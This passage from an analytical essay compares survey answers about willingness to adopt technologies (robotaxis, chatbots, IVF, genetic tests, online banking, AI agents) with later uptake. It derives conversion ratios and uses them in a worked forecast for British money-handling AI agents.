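People who have ridden in a robotaxi also seem more likely to prefer one to a taxi with a driver than people who have not. J.D. Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* gave riders a series of scenarios in which the two cost the same, and in one of these 77% preferred the robotaxi. In Britain, where the public could not yet hail a robotaxi, YouGov found in October 2025 that 6% would take the driverless taxi and 85% the one with a driver if cost and convenience were equal. If robotaxis become common in British cities, it will be unusually easy to compare that answer with what people do, because the question named the alternative and held the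 price constant.

Some advantages may become obvious only after launch. In Los Angeles, 21% of women felt safe from harassment or crime in a driverless taxi, compared with 13% in one with a driver. The shares of men who felt safe were similar (25% and 23%). None of the main reasons people gave Pew in 2017 for wanting to ride in a driverless car concerned being alone with a driver. Women were much less willing to ride than men in every survey that reported the difference (27% compared with 46% in 2021), so this advantage could narrow the gap.

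### Accidents, breakdowns and demand

Support for driverless cars and use of them have both held up in San Francisco despite much bad publicity. In 2023, when Waymo's rival Cruise was involved in several incidents, 44% of the city's voters supported autonomous vehicles and 51% opposed them. By July 2025, 67% supported them and 29% opposed them, according to *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) by GrowSF, an advocacy group that favours the cars. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that strong opposition fell from 35% to 16% and that the latest poll reached 802 voters.

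Americans in general, most of whom had never seen a robotaxi, grew more afraid of self-driving cars over part of the same period. CleanTechnica's *AAA Report Says Americans Don't Trust Autonomous Cars* (2024) reports that the motoring association AAA found 68% of drivers feared them, up from 55% in 2022. Familiarity may explain why San Francisco differed. Kovacs and colleagues suggested the same explanation for attitudes to IVF in Australia.

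In December 2025, power cuts left hundreds of Waymo cars stuck at San Francisco junctions. The next year, Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove into floodwater in San Antonio and ended up in a creek. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports a San Francisco Chronicle poll, taken after both events, in which 42% of voters thought self-driving cars were a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. This does not show that support had fallen from the 67% in GrowSF's poll, because the Chronicle offered a middle answer that many of those supporters might have chosen.

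Waymo's ridership kept growing. It was giving more than 250,000 rides a week across four cities in June 2025, and about 357,000 a week in California alone by September 2026, a record (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By October, it had carried "hundreds of thousands of riders" in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*), though that may be a count of trips.

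This evidence does not isolate the effect of an accident on demand. Hubbard describes a sluggish summer before the September record, which might reflect the publicity, the season or something else. Waymo was also adding cars and territory, which could hide a loss of customers in any one place. A better test would compare the change in ride requests after an incident in the affected city with the change over the same weeks in another city, but only the companies have that data.

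### From robots to chatbots

ChatGPT, the first chatbot to attract a mass public, appeared in November 2022. Nobody could have told a pollster in 2014 whether they would use it, and the nearest questions in Pew's survey that year were about much grander things. About half (51%) expected that within 50 years computers would create art as well as people do, and 45% did not. Sixty-five per cent thought it would be a change for the worse if lifelike robots became the main caregivers for old and ill people. (The survey also covered brain implants and altering children's DNA.)

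Those answers can't be used to calculate a conversion ratio, because they measure expectation and approval rather than willingness, but they can be compared with what people do now. In February 2026, 24% of adults used chatbots to make or edit images or videos, which respondents had thought could be up to 50 years away. Twenty per cent used them for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is not being cared for by a robot, so the 65% were not wrong about themselves. But a forecaster who took their answer to mean that people would not use machines for health or comfort at all would have been wrong about a fifth of adults.

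The commonest use is finding information (42%). Among people with jobs, 38% use chatbots for work.

### Concern and use

Since 2021 Pew has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows their answers, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), alongside the use of ChatGPT.

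| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | More concerned than excited, aged 18–29 | Use of ChatGPT, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | Not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | Released in November |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 44% |

Concern and use both rose over the whole period, but mostly at different times. Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, when the first people were trying ChatGPT, then stayed level while use more than doubled. A forecast of weak demand based on the 2023 jump would have been badly wrong.

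Young adults are the exception, because their concern has risen by 16 points since 2024. Two thirds of them (66%) used a chatbot in February 2026, and 55% were more concerned than excited in June. At least 21% of young adults would therefore be in both groups, which is about a third of the age group's chatbot users. However, Gottfried and colleagues found that ChatGPT use rose in the past year in every age group except the youngest. Worry may have begun to slow adoption among the young, or most of those who wanted to use ChatGPT may already have been using it.

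Attitudes to AI also match chatbot use poorly across age groups. Adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%) and the most likely to use a chatbot. People aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect harm (35%), and 23% of them use one. Attitudes and use match better across income groups, as upper-income adults are both more positive and heavier users.

#### Which comparisons use the same wording

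The wording of the concern question has stayed the same, according to Pew Research Center (2026), but the wording of the use question has changed. Until 2025 Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had "ever used" it. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they "ever use" it. The same change affects the rise in use of any chatbot from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. People who tried a chatbot once and gave up could say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so real growth was probably somewhat larger than the published figures. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, an ABC News report (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), missed this change and described the 49% as people who had used chatbots before.

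Three series use the same wording throughout: concern about AI since 2021, Gallup's question about owning a driverless car, and ChatGPT use from 2023 to 2025. There are no matching 2026 figures for the 2014 answers about robots and art or for Pew's driverless-car figures after 2017.

### Why people use what worries them

People may answer a pollster's questions about AI with society in mind, but decide whether to use a chatbot based on how it helps them. A worker may expect AI to destroy jobs, as 71% of Americans now do, and still use it to finish a report, because refusing would not save anyone's job. In the 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally.

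That difference is too small to account for the whole gap. Even when asked about their own lives, more people expected harm than benefit (31% against 23%). The time period probably matters as well, because people can like what a tool does for them now and still fear where it will lead in 20 years. Among chatbot users, 61% say the product helps their productivity and 9% say it hurts.

Chatbots are also easy to try. OpenAI made ChatGPT free from the start, and anyone with a web browser could test it in a minute and never return. Worried people therefore had little reason to abstain. A first robotaxi ride costs money, is possible only in certain cities and requires trusting a machine with one's life. The ease of trying a chatbot also means that many people counted as users are only occasional ones. Only about half of the 49% use a chatbot every day, and about three in ten use one less often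 than several times a week.

The best evidence that effort matters comes from the summaries that search engines now place above their results. Sixty per cent of adults read these summaries, which require no sign-up, and fewer use chatbots. Banks similarly got customers online by letting every account holder switch on the service with an existing PIN. There is less evidence on price. When Pew asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't, cost was not among the five reasons it offered.

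Another possibility is that respondents in earlier surveys pictured a different technology. When Pew first asked, in 2026, what kind of AI comes to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Fewer than one in 200 named driverless cars, or AI agents that carry out tasks for people. The shares naming chatbots and robots were presumably very different in 2021, before ChatGPT, so even identically worded questions may have measured concern about different technologies. The mismatch is clearer for driverless cars, because several surveys asked about buying a car and companies then sold taxi rides.

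For chatbots, low commitment seems the most important of these explanations. It accounts for the speed and level of adoption, and for why worry made so little difference. It also fits robotaxis, where more people said they would ride and far fewer did. But the two products differ in many other ways, and a comparison of two cases can't separate the effects of those differences.

### What non-users expect to do

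Pew's 2026 survey also asked the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots how likely they were to use one in the next 12 months, a forecast that researchers will soon be able to check. About 5% thought it extremely or very likely, 16% somewhat likely and 12% weren't sure. The rest thought it unlikely, including 40% who said they were "not at all likely". Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and 54% gave worry about their personal information.

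Chatbot use has been growing by about ten percentage points a year. If that continued and nobody stopped, about 20% of non-users would start by February 2027, roughly the share who thought they were at least somewhat likely to. But people who call themselves "somewhat likely" to do something often don't. If only half of the likely group started, about one in eight of the other non-users would have to start to keep up that growth. That is slightly more than the share of PHAROS participants who took the Huntington's test after planning not to, and it would have to happen within a year. Either growth is about to slow, or many people who now say they won't use a chatbot will be using one by early 2027.

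## What the past cases have in common and where they differ

Pollsters will be able to check the chatbot non-users' answers in early 2027. The table below compares those answers with older surveys, most of which have already been checked against later adoption. An asterisk marks a figure that is weak because it rests on a guess, a small or unrepresentative sample, or a comparison of different groups of people. The table omits cystic fibrosis carrier tests because no figure is available for the share of people who said they would take one, and mail-order genetic tests because nobody has matched their buyers to an earlier survey.

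| Case | Question and year | Stated share | Eligible population | Uptake | Conversion ratio | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, United States | Would consider it if infertile, 1978 | 55%* | Women who have had medical help to get pregnant* | 15%* by 2023 | 0.28* | Probably too high |
| Huntington's test | Would take it, before 1986 | 66% | British adults at 50% risk | 17.4% by 2014 | 0.26 | Too high |
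| Breast cancer gene tests | Would take one, 1990–2002 | 66% | People offered a test* | 59% | 0.89* | Slightly too high |
| Gene therapy | Would have it to prevent a serious disease, 1986 | 78% | Nobody yet | None | None | Unknown |
| Cryonics, United States | Chosen from a list, 2019 | 3%* | All adults | 0.001% | 0.0004* | Far too high |
| Home banking, United States | Would subscribe, early 1980s | About 50%* | Homes with a computer and modem* | 5%* by 1985 | 0.1* | Far too high |
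| Online banking, United States | Interested, about 1996 | 21%* | All adults | 25% in 2005, 51% in 2013 | 1.2*, then 2.4* | Too high at first, later too low |
| Online banking, Britain | Expect to use it within five years, 1996 | 31% | All adults | 30% in 2007 | 1.0*, six years late | Too early |
| Driverless taxis, Los Angeles | Would ride, given the chance, 2014 | 52%* | Residents of the area served* | 15%* by 2026 | 0.3* | Too high so far |
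| Chatbots, United States | At least somewhat likely to start within a year, 2026 | 21% of non-users | Non-users | Due in 2027 | None yet | Unknown |
| GPS phones, American students | Chance of having bought one by a given date, 2000s | 43%* | The students followed | 44%* after two years | 1.0* | About right |

Of the nine rows that have a ratio, five have one below 0.5, the lowest value that Manski's bounds allow, and the median is 0.3. Every ratio except the Huntington's one relies on at least one weak figure. The time between asking people about a technology and counting its adoption ranges from two years for the GPS phones to more than 40 for IVF.

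Five generalisations seem plausible:

- *Permission*: approval says more about whether a technology will be permitted than about who will use it.
- *Obstacles*: stated willingness overpredicts when use takes effort, money or unwelcome knowledge.
- *Refusals*: people who say no are more reliable than people who say yes.
- *Match*: the gap shrinks when the question matches the product and the way people are offered it.
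- *Ease*: forecasts come out too low when the product becomes cheap, improves or arrives by default.

The next table tests each of them against each case. A dash means that the case has no evidence either way.

| Case | Permission | Obstacles | Refusals | Match | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | Fits | Fits | – | Fits | Against |
| Huntington's test | – | Fits | Fits | Against | Against |
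| Breast cancer gene tests | – | Against | – | Mixed | – |
| Gene therapy | Fits | – | – | – | – |
| Cryonics | Fits | Fits | Fits | Mixed | – |
| Home banking, 1980s | – | Fits | – | Fits | – |
| Online banking, United States | – | Mixed | – | – | Fits |
| Online banking, Britain | – | Mixed | Against | – | Fits |
| Driverless taxis | Against | Fits | – | Fits | – |
| Chatbots | Mixed | – | – | – | – |
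| GPS phones | – | Against | Mixed | Fits | – |

### Approval and permission

Cryonics is the clearest case in favour. Few of the people Gillett and colleagues surveyed wanted to ban it, it is legal, and hardly anyone has signed up. But governments have permitted every technology in the table, so these cases can't show whether disapproval leads to a ban.

In San Francisco, 51% of voters opposed autonomous vehicles in 2023, but California's regulator still let Waymo and Cruise expand their paid rides there that August. Two months later, the state suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, so the accident evidently influenced officials more than voters' opposition had.

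Approval has some value for predicting use. Hardly anyone who opposed IVF said they would have it, but most people with moral objections to gene therapy would have accepted it. Some objections persist when people need the technology themselves and others don't, and a poll of healthy people is a poor way to tell which will.

### Effort, money and unwelcome knowledge

Breast cancer gene tests are a weaker counterexample than they look. They seem to be the strongest because they can bring very unwelcome news and the ratio is still 0.89, but that ratio compares averages from mostly separate studies. *Uptake rates for breast cancer genetic testing* (Ropka, Wenzel and colleagues, 2006) drew on 25 studies of hypothetical decisions, 14 of real ones, and only one more that measured both. Stated uptake ranged from 20% to 96% across studies and real uptake from 25% to 96%, so the averages could easily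 agree by luck.

The GPS phones are a better counterexample because they cost money and the students still predicted the number of buyers almost exactly. The students knew what a phone was for, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters as well as cost.

Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, tested whether consumers are less likely to follow through on plans to acquire more novel products. In 2004, American consumers named the communication and entertainment products they meant to acquire within six months. They rated each product on whether it would let them do new things, whether they would have to change their habits, and how unsure they were about its benefits and how to weigh those against its costs. Four months later, 620 of them reported whether they had followed through on 1,738 of these plans. Alexander's model estimated a 28–37% chance that someone who planned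 to acquire a plasma television, the least novel product, had done so. For blogging services, the most novel, the chance was 13–19%.

Plasma televisions were among the most expensive products on the list, so price can't explain the difference, and adjusting for price made the effect of novelty larger. The difference also grew as the months passed. But the 1,738 intentions concerned only about 20 products, which makes the result less certain. When Alexander treated each product as one observation, novelty had a clear effect only after adjusting for price and for how many people already owned the product.

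### Refusals

Research on health behaviour strongly supports the rule. Conner and Norman's *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?* cites reviews in which 97–98% of people who did not intend to do something did not do it, while only 26–42% of those who intended to do it did. One likely reason, according to the National Cancer Institute, is that people say they will do what they think they ought to do, such as going for cancer screening.

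The refusers' accuracy depends partly on overall uptake. When hardly anyone adopts a technology, nearly everyone who says no will be right, including people who gave the question no thought. Cryonics fits the rule only in this sense. High uptake limits how many refusers can be right. If 40% of people say no and uptake later reaches 80%, at least half of the refusers must have changed their minds.

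With Covid-19 vaccination, the rule reversed within six months. KFF (2021), an American health research organisation, interviewed a national sample of adults in January 2021 and contacted them again that summer.

| Answer in January 2021 | Vaccinated six months later |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | 92% |
| Wait and see | 54% |
| Only if required, or definitely not | 24% |

Of the people who said they would have the vaccine, 92% did, and 76% of the firmest refusers did not. About 42% of adults had planned to have it as soon as possible, and 60% had a first dose between the two interviews, so the ratio of actual to planned uptake was about 1.4. The vaccine was free and easy to get, and people faced much more social pressure to have it than to adopt any technology in the table. Among those who changed their minds, a quarter said they were persuaded by seeing other people have it without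 side effects. Some employers also required it, and people who had answered "only if required" and then had it under such a rule had predicted their own behaviour correctly.

British online banking shows the same reversal over a longer period, since between a quarter and a half of refusers had probably switched by 2019. For the GPS phones, the method predicted buyers and non-buyers about equally well. About 83% of the students it marked as buyers bought one, and about 85% of those it marked as non-buyers did not.

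So the rule seems reliable for forecasts of a year or two and for technologies that stay rare, but it is much less reliable for forecasting what most people will be doing in 20 years.

### Matching the question to the product and the offer

Several cases support this rule. The IVF forecast comes much closer to later use when it counts only the women who preferred IVF to adoption, and far fewer people chose cryonics from a list of alternatives than said yes when asked about it alone.

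The Huntington's surveys are the main counterexample to the idea that a realistic description closes the gap between stated interest and adoption. Most people in the largest survey said they would take a test even if there was no treatment, and clinics later offered that kind of test. A realistic description of cryonics did not close the gap either.

Matching can also make a gap larger, as it did for breast cancer gene tests when Craufurd and colleagues studied only people at risk.

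The way a test is offered matters less when the groups offered it differ a lot. Letters attract few people to cystic fibrosis carrier testing. Clinical Edge's *Genetic Testing Uptake in Breast Cancer Patients* reports a study in which patients received a standard letter instead of face-to-face counselling, and 67% of them (539 of 805) took the test. They already had cancer, so the result was relevant to their own treatment. A forecast that assumed low uptake from letters would have been far too low for these patients.

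### Forecasts that came out too low

Online banking supports this rule in both countries, and McKinsey's forecast for mobile phones underestimated adoption by even more. But when a product improves, adoption often still doesn't exceed the share of people who said they would use it. In Britain, testing for Huntington's disease declined within a few years after a simpler, direct test became available. IVF works far more often now than it did in 1978, but the share of women who use it still hasn't clearly reached the share who said they would.

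The outcomes probably differed because of what each improvement changed. A more accurate Huntington's test doesn't help someone who doesn't want to know the result. Better IVF appeals to more infertile couples but doesn't increase the number of infertile couples. Online banking improved while the eligible population was growing and banks were making the alternatives less convenient. The population eligible for vaccination didn't grow in the same way, but employers' rules pushed people to get vaccinated. A forecaster should therefore expect a forecast to be too low when the eligible group is likely to expand or when someone with power over users wants them to switch. A fall in price alone is a weaker reason to expect this.

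### Cases nobody remembers

The table is not a random sample. Writers keep discussing IVF because opinion seemed to swing and cryonics because hardly anyone buys it, but they have little reason to discuss a survey that correctly predicted demand for a dull product. The table's ratios are therefore probably more extreme, in both directions, than those of surveys in general.

The past cases leave out technologies that never went on sale. Suppose 50% of people say they would use each of 20 future products. Ten never go on sale, and the other ten reach 15% uptake. Among the ten that do go on sale, the ratio of actual to stated use is 0.3. A forecaster who applies that ratio to all 20 will predict 15% uptake for each, which is right for half of them but twice the overall average of 7.5%.

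A fairer test uses a list of technologies made before their outcomes were known. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) provides one. In 1972 interviewers described 12 technologies to 980 adults in California, and in 1974 they repeated the questions with 316 new respondents and 472 of the original ones. La Porte and Metlay chose several kinds of technology, from the familiar to the esoteric, and measured support on a scale from −3 to +3. The last column below is a rough judgement of whether each technology is routine in the United States now.

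| Technology | Support in 1972 | Routine now? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast urban rail | 1.83 | Yes, in some large cities |
| Solar power from satellites | 1.42 | No |
| Organ transplants | 1.35 | Yes |
| Nuclear power | 1.23 | Yes |
| Cable television with many channels | 0.99 | Yes |
| Fast planes that need only short runways | 0.88 | No |
| Missile defence | 0.87 | Limited |
| Supersonic airliners | 0.50 | No |
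| Drugs that alter brain responses | 0.30 | Yes |
| Travel to other planets | −0.25 | No |
| Inherited genetic changes | −0.70 | No |
| Computer data banks on the public | −0.79 | Yes |

Six of the 12 technologies are now routine, and four of those six were in the better-supported half of the list. A random ordering would do at least that well 28% of the time, or 50% of the time if limited missile defence counts as a success. Whether a technology already existed predicted its adoption better than support did. All six successes were in use in some form by 1972, while most of the others were still in development or further off.

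The ranking barely changed between 1972 and 1974, so unstable opinions can't explain the poor result. Data banks came last both times, and their score fell to −1.38. *They watch and wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973), an earlier paper on the 1972 answers, suggested that politicians could win approval by curtailing data banks. Congress passed a Privacy Act in 1974, but it covered federal agencies, and companies' files on the public kept growing. Nuclear power had strong support both times, yet American utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century.

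A proper scoring would need stricter rules than the table's last column. Someone would have to define "routine" and fix a date first, then ask judges who had not seen the support scores to rate each outcome. Technologies that never arrived would stay in and count as zero. Technologies that individuals choose, such as cable television, would need separate treatment from those that governments build, such as missile defence. The 1972 survey could test only ranking, since it measured support rather than willingness. Respondents also said how much each technology would change their own lives, and data banks ranked fifth on that question instead of last. But the upper half of that ranking contains four of the six successes, as the upper half of the support ranking does, so it did no better overall.

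Twelve technologies are too few to support firm conclusions, but other surveys could add more. Government Technology's *Does America Want a Technology Revolution?* describes a 2014 Pew survey that asked 1,001 adults about several future technologies. Scoring a few dozen such surveys by the same rules would give a much better estimate of the typical error than the cases people happen to remember.

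### Adjusting a stated share

Until somebody does that, a forecaster can still correct a raw survey figure systematically. Suppose a company plans to charge £200 for a blood test that estimates the risk of dementia, and 60% of adults in a survey say they would take it.

1. *Define the eligible population.* The company will sell only to people aged 50 and over, and 45% of them said yes, so the forecast starts from 45%. The forecaster should also write down whether the group will grow. An early British estimate that 18% of people at risk had taken the Huntington's test after only four years was too high, as Baig and colleagues explain, partly because it assumed a fixed number of people at risk.

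2. *Match the question.* The survey should name the price, what the result could lead to, the alternatives and a time limit. It should also separate strong answers from weak ones. In a study of exercise that Conner and Norman describe, 51% of people who gave their intention the top score of 7 went on to do the recommended amount, compared with 28% of those who scored it 5. Suppose that the better question brings the share down to 30%.

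3. *Choose comparison cases.* The forecaster should choose them for similar obstacles and a similar offer, and write down the reasons before looking at the ratios. The Huntington's test resembles the dementia test if doctors can do nothing about the result, and breast cancer tests resemble it if they can. A ratio from a vague question will discount too much if the new question is precise. A purchase rate from an established product will discount too little, and Alexander's results suggest roughly halving it for a very unfamiliar one.

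4. *Apply a range.* Multiplying 30% by 0.26 and by 0.89 gives 8% to 27%. With no good comparison case, the forecaster might use most of the ratios in the first table, from 0.1 to 1.2, which gives 3% to 36%. If doctors might add the test to routine check-ups, the upper limit should be higher still.

5. *Date the forecast.* "Between 8% and 27% of people aged 50 and over, ten years after launch" is a claim that somebody can check. The chance that the test never goes on sale belongs beside it as a separate number. If that chance is one in four, folding it into the range would produce a figure that is wrong whether the test arrives or not.

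The weak point is the choice of comparison cases. In 1996 the obvious comparison for online banking was the home banking of the 1980s, which had a ratio of adoption to interest of 0.1. Multiplying that by the 21% of people interested in online banking would have predicted 2% adoption, which was correct that year but about 25 times too low by 2013. A forecaster who dated the estimate and redid it when banks dropped their fees might have noticed that it no longer held.

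## Autonomous AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, such as buying goods, booking travel, writing code or answering messages. Unlike a chatbot that can only list the cheapest flights, an agent can book one. Companies already sell agents, so early usage figures can be compared with survey answers. Forecasters face much the same difficulty as they did with online banking in 1996, because it is unclear whether people will have to seek agents out and pay for them, as they did with the home banking of the 1980s, or will find them switched on in software they already have.

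### What people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had already used AI. After explaining what an AI agent was, they described one task from each of nine areas of life and asked how much of each task participants would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. Participants chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers and "none" in 16%. Since 62% of the sample had a positive attitude to AI, the general public would probably want to delegate less.

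*AI Consumer Research*, a study for Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers only money but has a much better sample. The research company Yonder questioned 5,026 British bank customers in April 2026. Each person saw one of five services in three versions. 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that only gave advice if it were available now, 30% one that acted after asking permission each time, and 20% one that acted alone within rules the customer had set. Only 4% said they would "definitely" use the autonomous version. Everyone saw that version last, so some may have refused it because it looked extreme beside the others.

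Other surveys in 2026 asked shorter questions about a wider range of tasks. In June YouGov asked 1,126 American citizens what they would let AI do without human review. The consulting firm EY surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), asking them to choose between AI that acts alone, AI as an assistant and no AI. The research firm Gartner (2026) asked 322 American consumers whether they would let AI make purchase decisions.

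| Area | What the AI would do alone | Share in favour | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Apply discounts or loyalty offers | 36% | EY |
| Everyday | Handle phone calls and messages | 28% | YouGov |
| Everyday | All of a communication task | 25% | Wheeler and colleagues |
| Everyday | All of a travel task | 21% | Wheeler and colleagues |
| Everyday | Decide on household supplies or toiletries | 11% at most | Gartner |
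| Money | Negotiate the price of a major purchase | 28% | YouGov |
| Money | Manage insurance | 24% | FCA |
| Money | Move money between accounts | 16% | FCA |
| Money | Make investment decisions | 14% | EY |
| Health | All of a physical health task | 10% | Wheeler and colleagues |
| Health | All of a mental health or emotional support task | 10% | Wheeler and colleagues |
| Law | Represent them in a dispute | 25% at most | YouGov |

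Wheeler and colleagues provide the best evidence that stakes matter, because the same people judged every area. They were about two and a half times as likely to hand over a whole communication task as a whole health task. For legal disputes, YouGov published only the share who definitely would not let AI represent them (55%), so the 25% is an upper limit, since no task outside the top three could have scored higher.

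Across two surveys, more people said they would let AI negotiate a major purchase than said they would let it choose washing powder, so stakes alone don't explain people's willingness to delegate to AI. The difference is probably because the surveys asked different questions.

Survey answers about letting AI agents shop vary widely with the wording of the question. In a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, reported by Chain Store Age, 9% would let an agent shop entirely on its own, including paying. In another 2026 poll, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without their approving that transaction. Someone who would let an agent reorder toilet paper could say yes to the second question and no to the first.

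A separate YouGov survey found that 68% of Americans would never trust AI to act for them without reviewing each action. If that figure and the 69% were both right, at least 37% of Americans would hold both views.

Small changes to the offer also affect people's answers. According to Retail Dive, 42% of American millennials would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the item within a week, but only about a third would without that safeguard. Some answers also change over time. HomePage News' *Survey Foretells Future of Brands Marketing to AI Agents* (2026) reports that shoppers' openness to AI handling the checkout rose from 34% to 80% in a year. The figures come from Omnisend, which sells marketing software to retailers. A change in the question or the sample seems a more likely explanation than so many shoppers changing their minds.

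### How many people use agents

In EY's survey, 16% of people said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted on their behalf. About 10% had used an agent to buy something, and 11% had let AI manage their finances or do banking tasks without their intervention.

People interpret survey questions about AI agents loosely. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% of 2,026 American adults surveyed said they used an AI agent every week for a personal task. Yet only 49% of American adults used any chatbot in February 2026. Many respondents must have counted something else, such as a voice assistant or the summaries above search results.

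Company records avoid this problem but cover one product at a time. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used OpenAI's records of Codex, an agent that writes code and does other computer work. Over 28 days ending in June 2026, fewer than 1% of people active on personal accounts used it, compared with 17.3% of those on business accounts and nearly all of OpenAI's staff. Weekly users had grown more than fivefold since January.

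The 1% understates agent use, because people use other agents and ChatGPT also takes some actions. In one week in June, 21.9% of ChatGPT's responses involved an outside tool, such as a web browser. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, and found that early use was spread across work, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. Retailers can't supply the missing data. *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a shopper whose agent finds a retailer but who then buys elsewhere.

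In the FCA survey, 16% of respondents used AI for personal finance, and 14% of those users gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That is about 2% of all bank customers, whereas 13% said they would give an AI real-time access to their financial data. The ratio of people who gave access to people who said they would is therefore roughly 0.17. This is an upper limit, since some of the 2% had probably shared something other than their bank accounts. Some willing people may not have found a service that offered real-time access.

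### Who decides

#### Individuals

Most of these surveys describe only one kind of adopter, people who sign up for an agent themselves. Their view of the particular task seems to matter more than their view of AI in general. In Wheeler and colleagues' model, each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with nearly half a point more delegation, and having used AI for the same task was also associated with more delegation. General attitude to AI had no clear effect once the model included these factors, although part of its effect may work through trust.

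Price could sharply reduce the number of individual users. In the same study, the median amount people would pay for an automated version of a task was $5 a month, and about 30% of answers were $0. Most of the surveys in the table did not mention a price.

#### Employers

An employer can give staff an AI agent regardless of what the staff think of it. In YouGov's June survey, 43% of American workers said they definitely would not let AI monitor their productivity and report to their manager, but managers don't normally let workers decide this. Workers' attitudes matter more for how much they use the agent once they have it, and for whether they object strongly enough to change the policy.

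The gap between personal and business accounts in the Codex data suggests that employers have a large effect on adoption. Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption patterns would be similar everywhere if they depended only on what the model could do. But firms that buy business accounts probably also employ more programmers, which would explain part of the gap.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on who is surveyed. In February 2026, 41% of American employees told Gallup that their organisation had brought in AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, drew on a US Census Bureau survey of all kinds of employers, most of them small, and found that about 18% of American firms used AI. Weighting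 firms by their number of employees raises that figure to 32%.

Workers also adopt AI without waiting for their employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that staff used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, including some that had not formally adopted it.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Among those at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling up agents in some part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

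Firms have predicted their own use of AI much better than consumers usually predict theirs. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and Highfill and Samuels compared the answers with later use in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error at two percentage points or less. The early forecasts were too high. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% did by the second quarter of 2026.

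That result is less impressive than it looks, because most firms that expect to use AI already do. Still, a forecast of no change from the 18% would have been off by about three points instead of one. The firms' task was also easier because they were looking only six months ahead and could carry out their own plans. Predictions of AI's consequences were less accurate. In the McKinsey surveys, the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a year later that it had.

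#### Suppliers

Companies that make phones, browsers and office software can put an agent in front of millions of people who never asked for one. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT may set off a web search or run a program without having decided to use an agent. With these products, individuals decide only whether to switch the feature off. The 41% of British bank customers who would "definitely not" use autonomous AI may therefore be a better guide to how many people would switch it off than the 20% in favour are to how many would use it.

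Suppliers can also prevent willing people from using agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents from its site. Public attitudes influence suppliers mainly through complaints, lost customers and pressure on regulators, so the effect is slow and hard to measure with a survey.

### A forecast for agents that handle money

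The FCA's 20% is the best starting point for a worked forecast. The sample is large, and the question described what the AI would do, so respondents didn't have to know what "agent" means. The eligible population is every British adult with a bank account, or 98% of adults. The question named no price, provider or deadline, much like the questions asked in the earlier cases, so the ratios from those cases can be applied to the 20% without a further discount.

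| Comparison case | Kind of choice | Conversion ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home banking, 1980s | Deliberate and costly | 0.1 | 2% |
| Huntington's test | Deliberate and costly | 0.26 | 5% |
| IVF | Deliberate and costly | 0.28 | 6% |
| Driverless taxis | Deliberate and costly | 0.3 | 6% |
| Online banking, United States, after five years | Free or by default | 0.9 | 18% |
| Online banking, Britain, after 11 years | Free or by default | 1.0 | 20% |
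| Covid-19 vaccination | Free or by default | 1.4 | 28% |
| Online banking, United States, after 17 years | Free or by default | 2.4 | 48% |

The figures range from 2% to 6% for deliberate, costly choices and from 18% to 48% for free or default ones. The lowest figure in the second group is three times the highest in the first, so the choice of comparison matters far more than any survey error.

The groups involve some judgement. The table leaves out breast cancer gene tests, which would give 18%, because clinics chose whom to offer them to, and cryonics because nobody knows whether it works. The 17-year figure is there because chatbots reached half of American adults in little more than three years, a level online banking did not reach until 2013.

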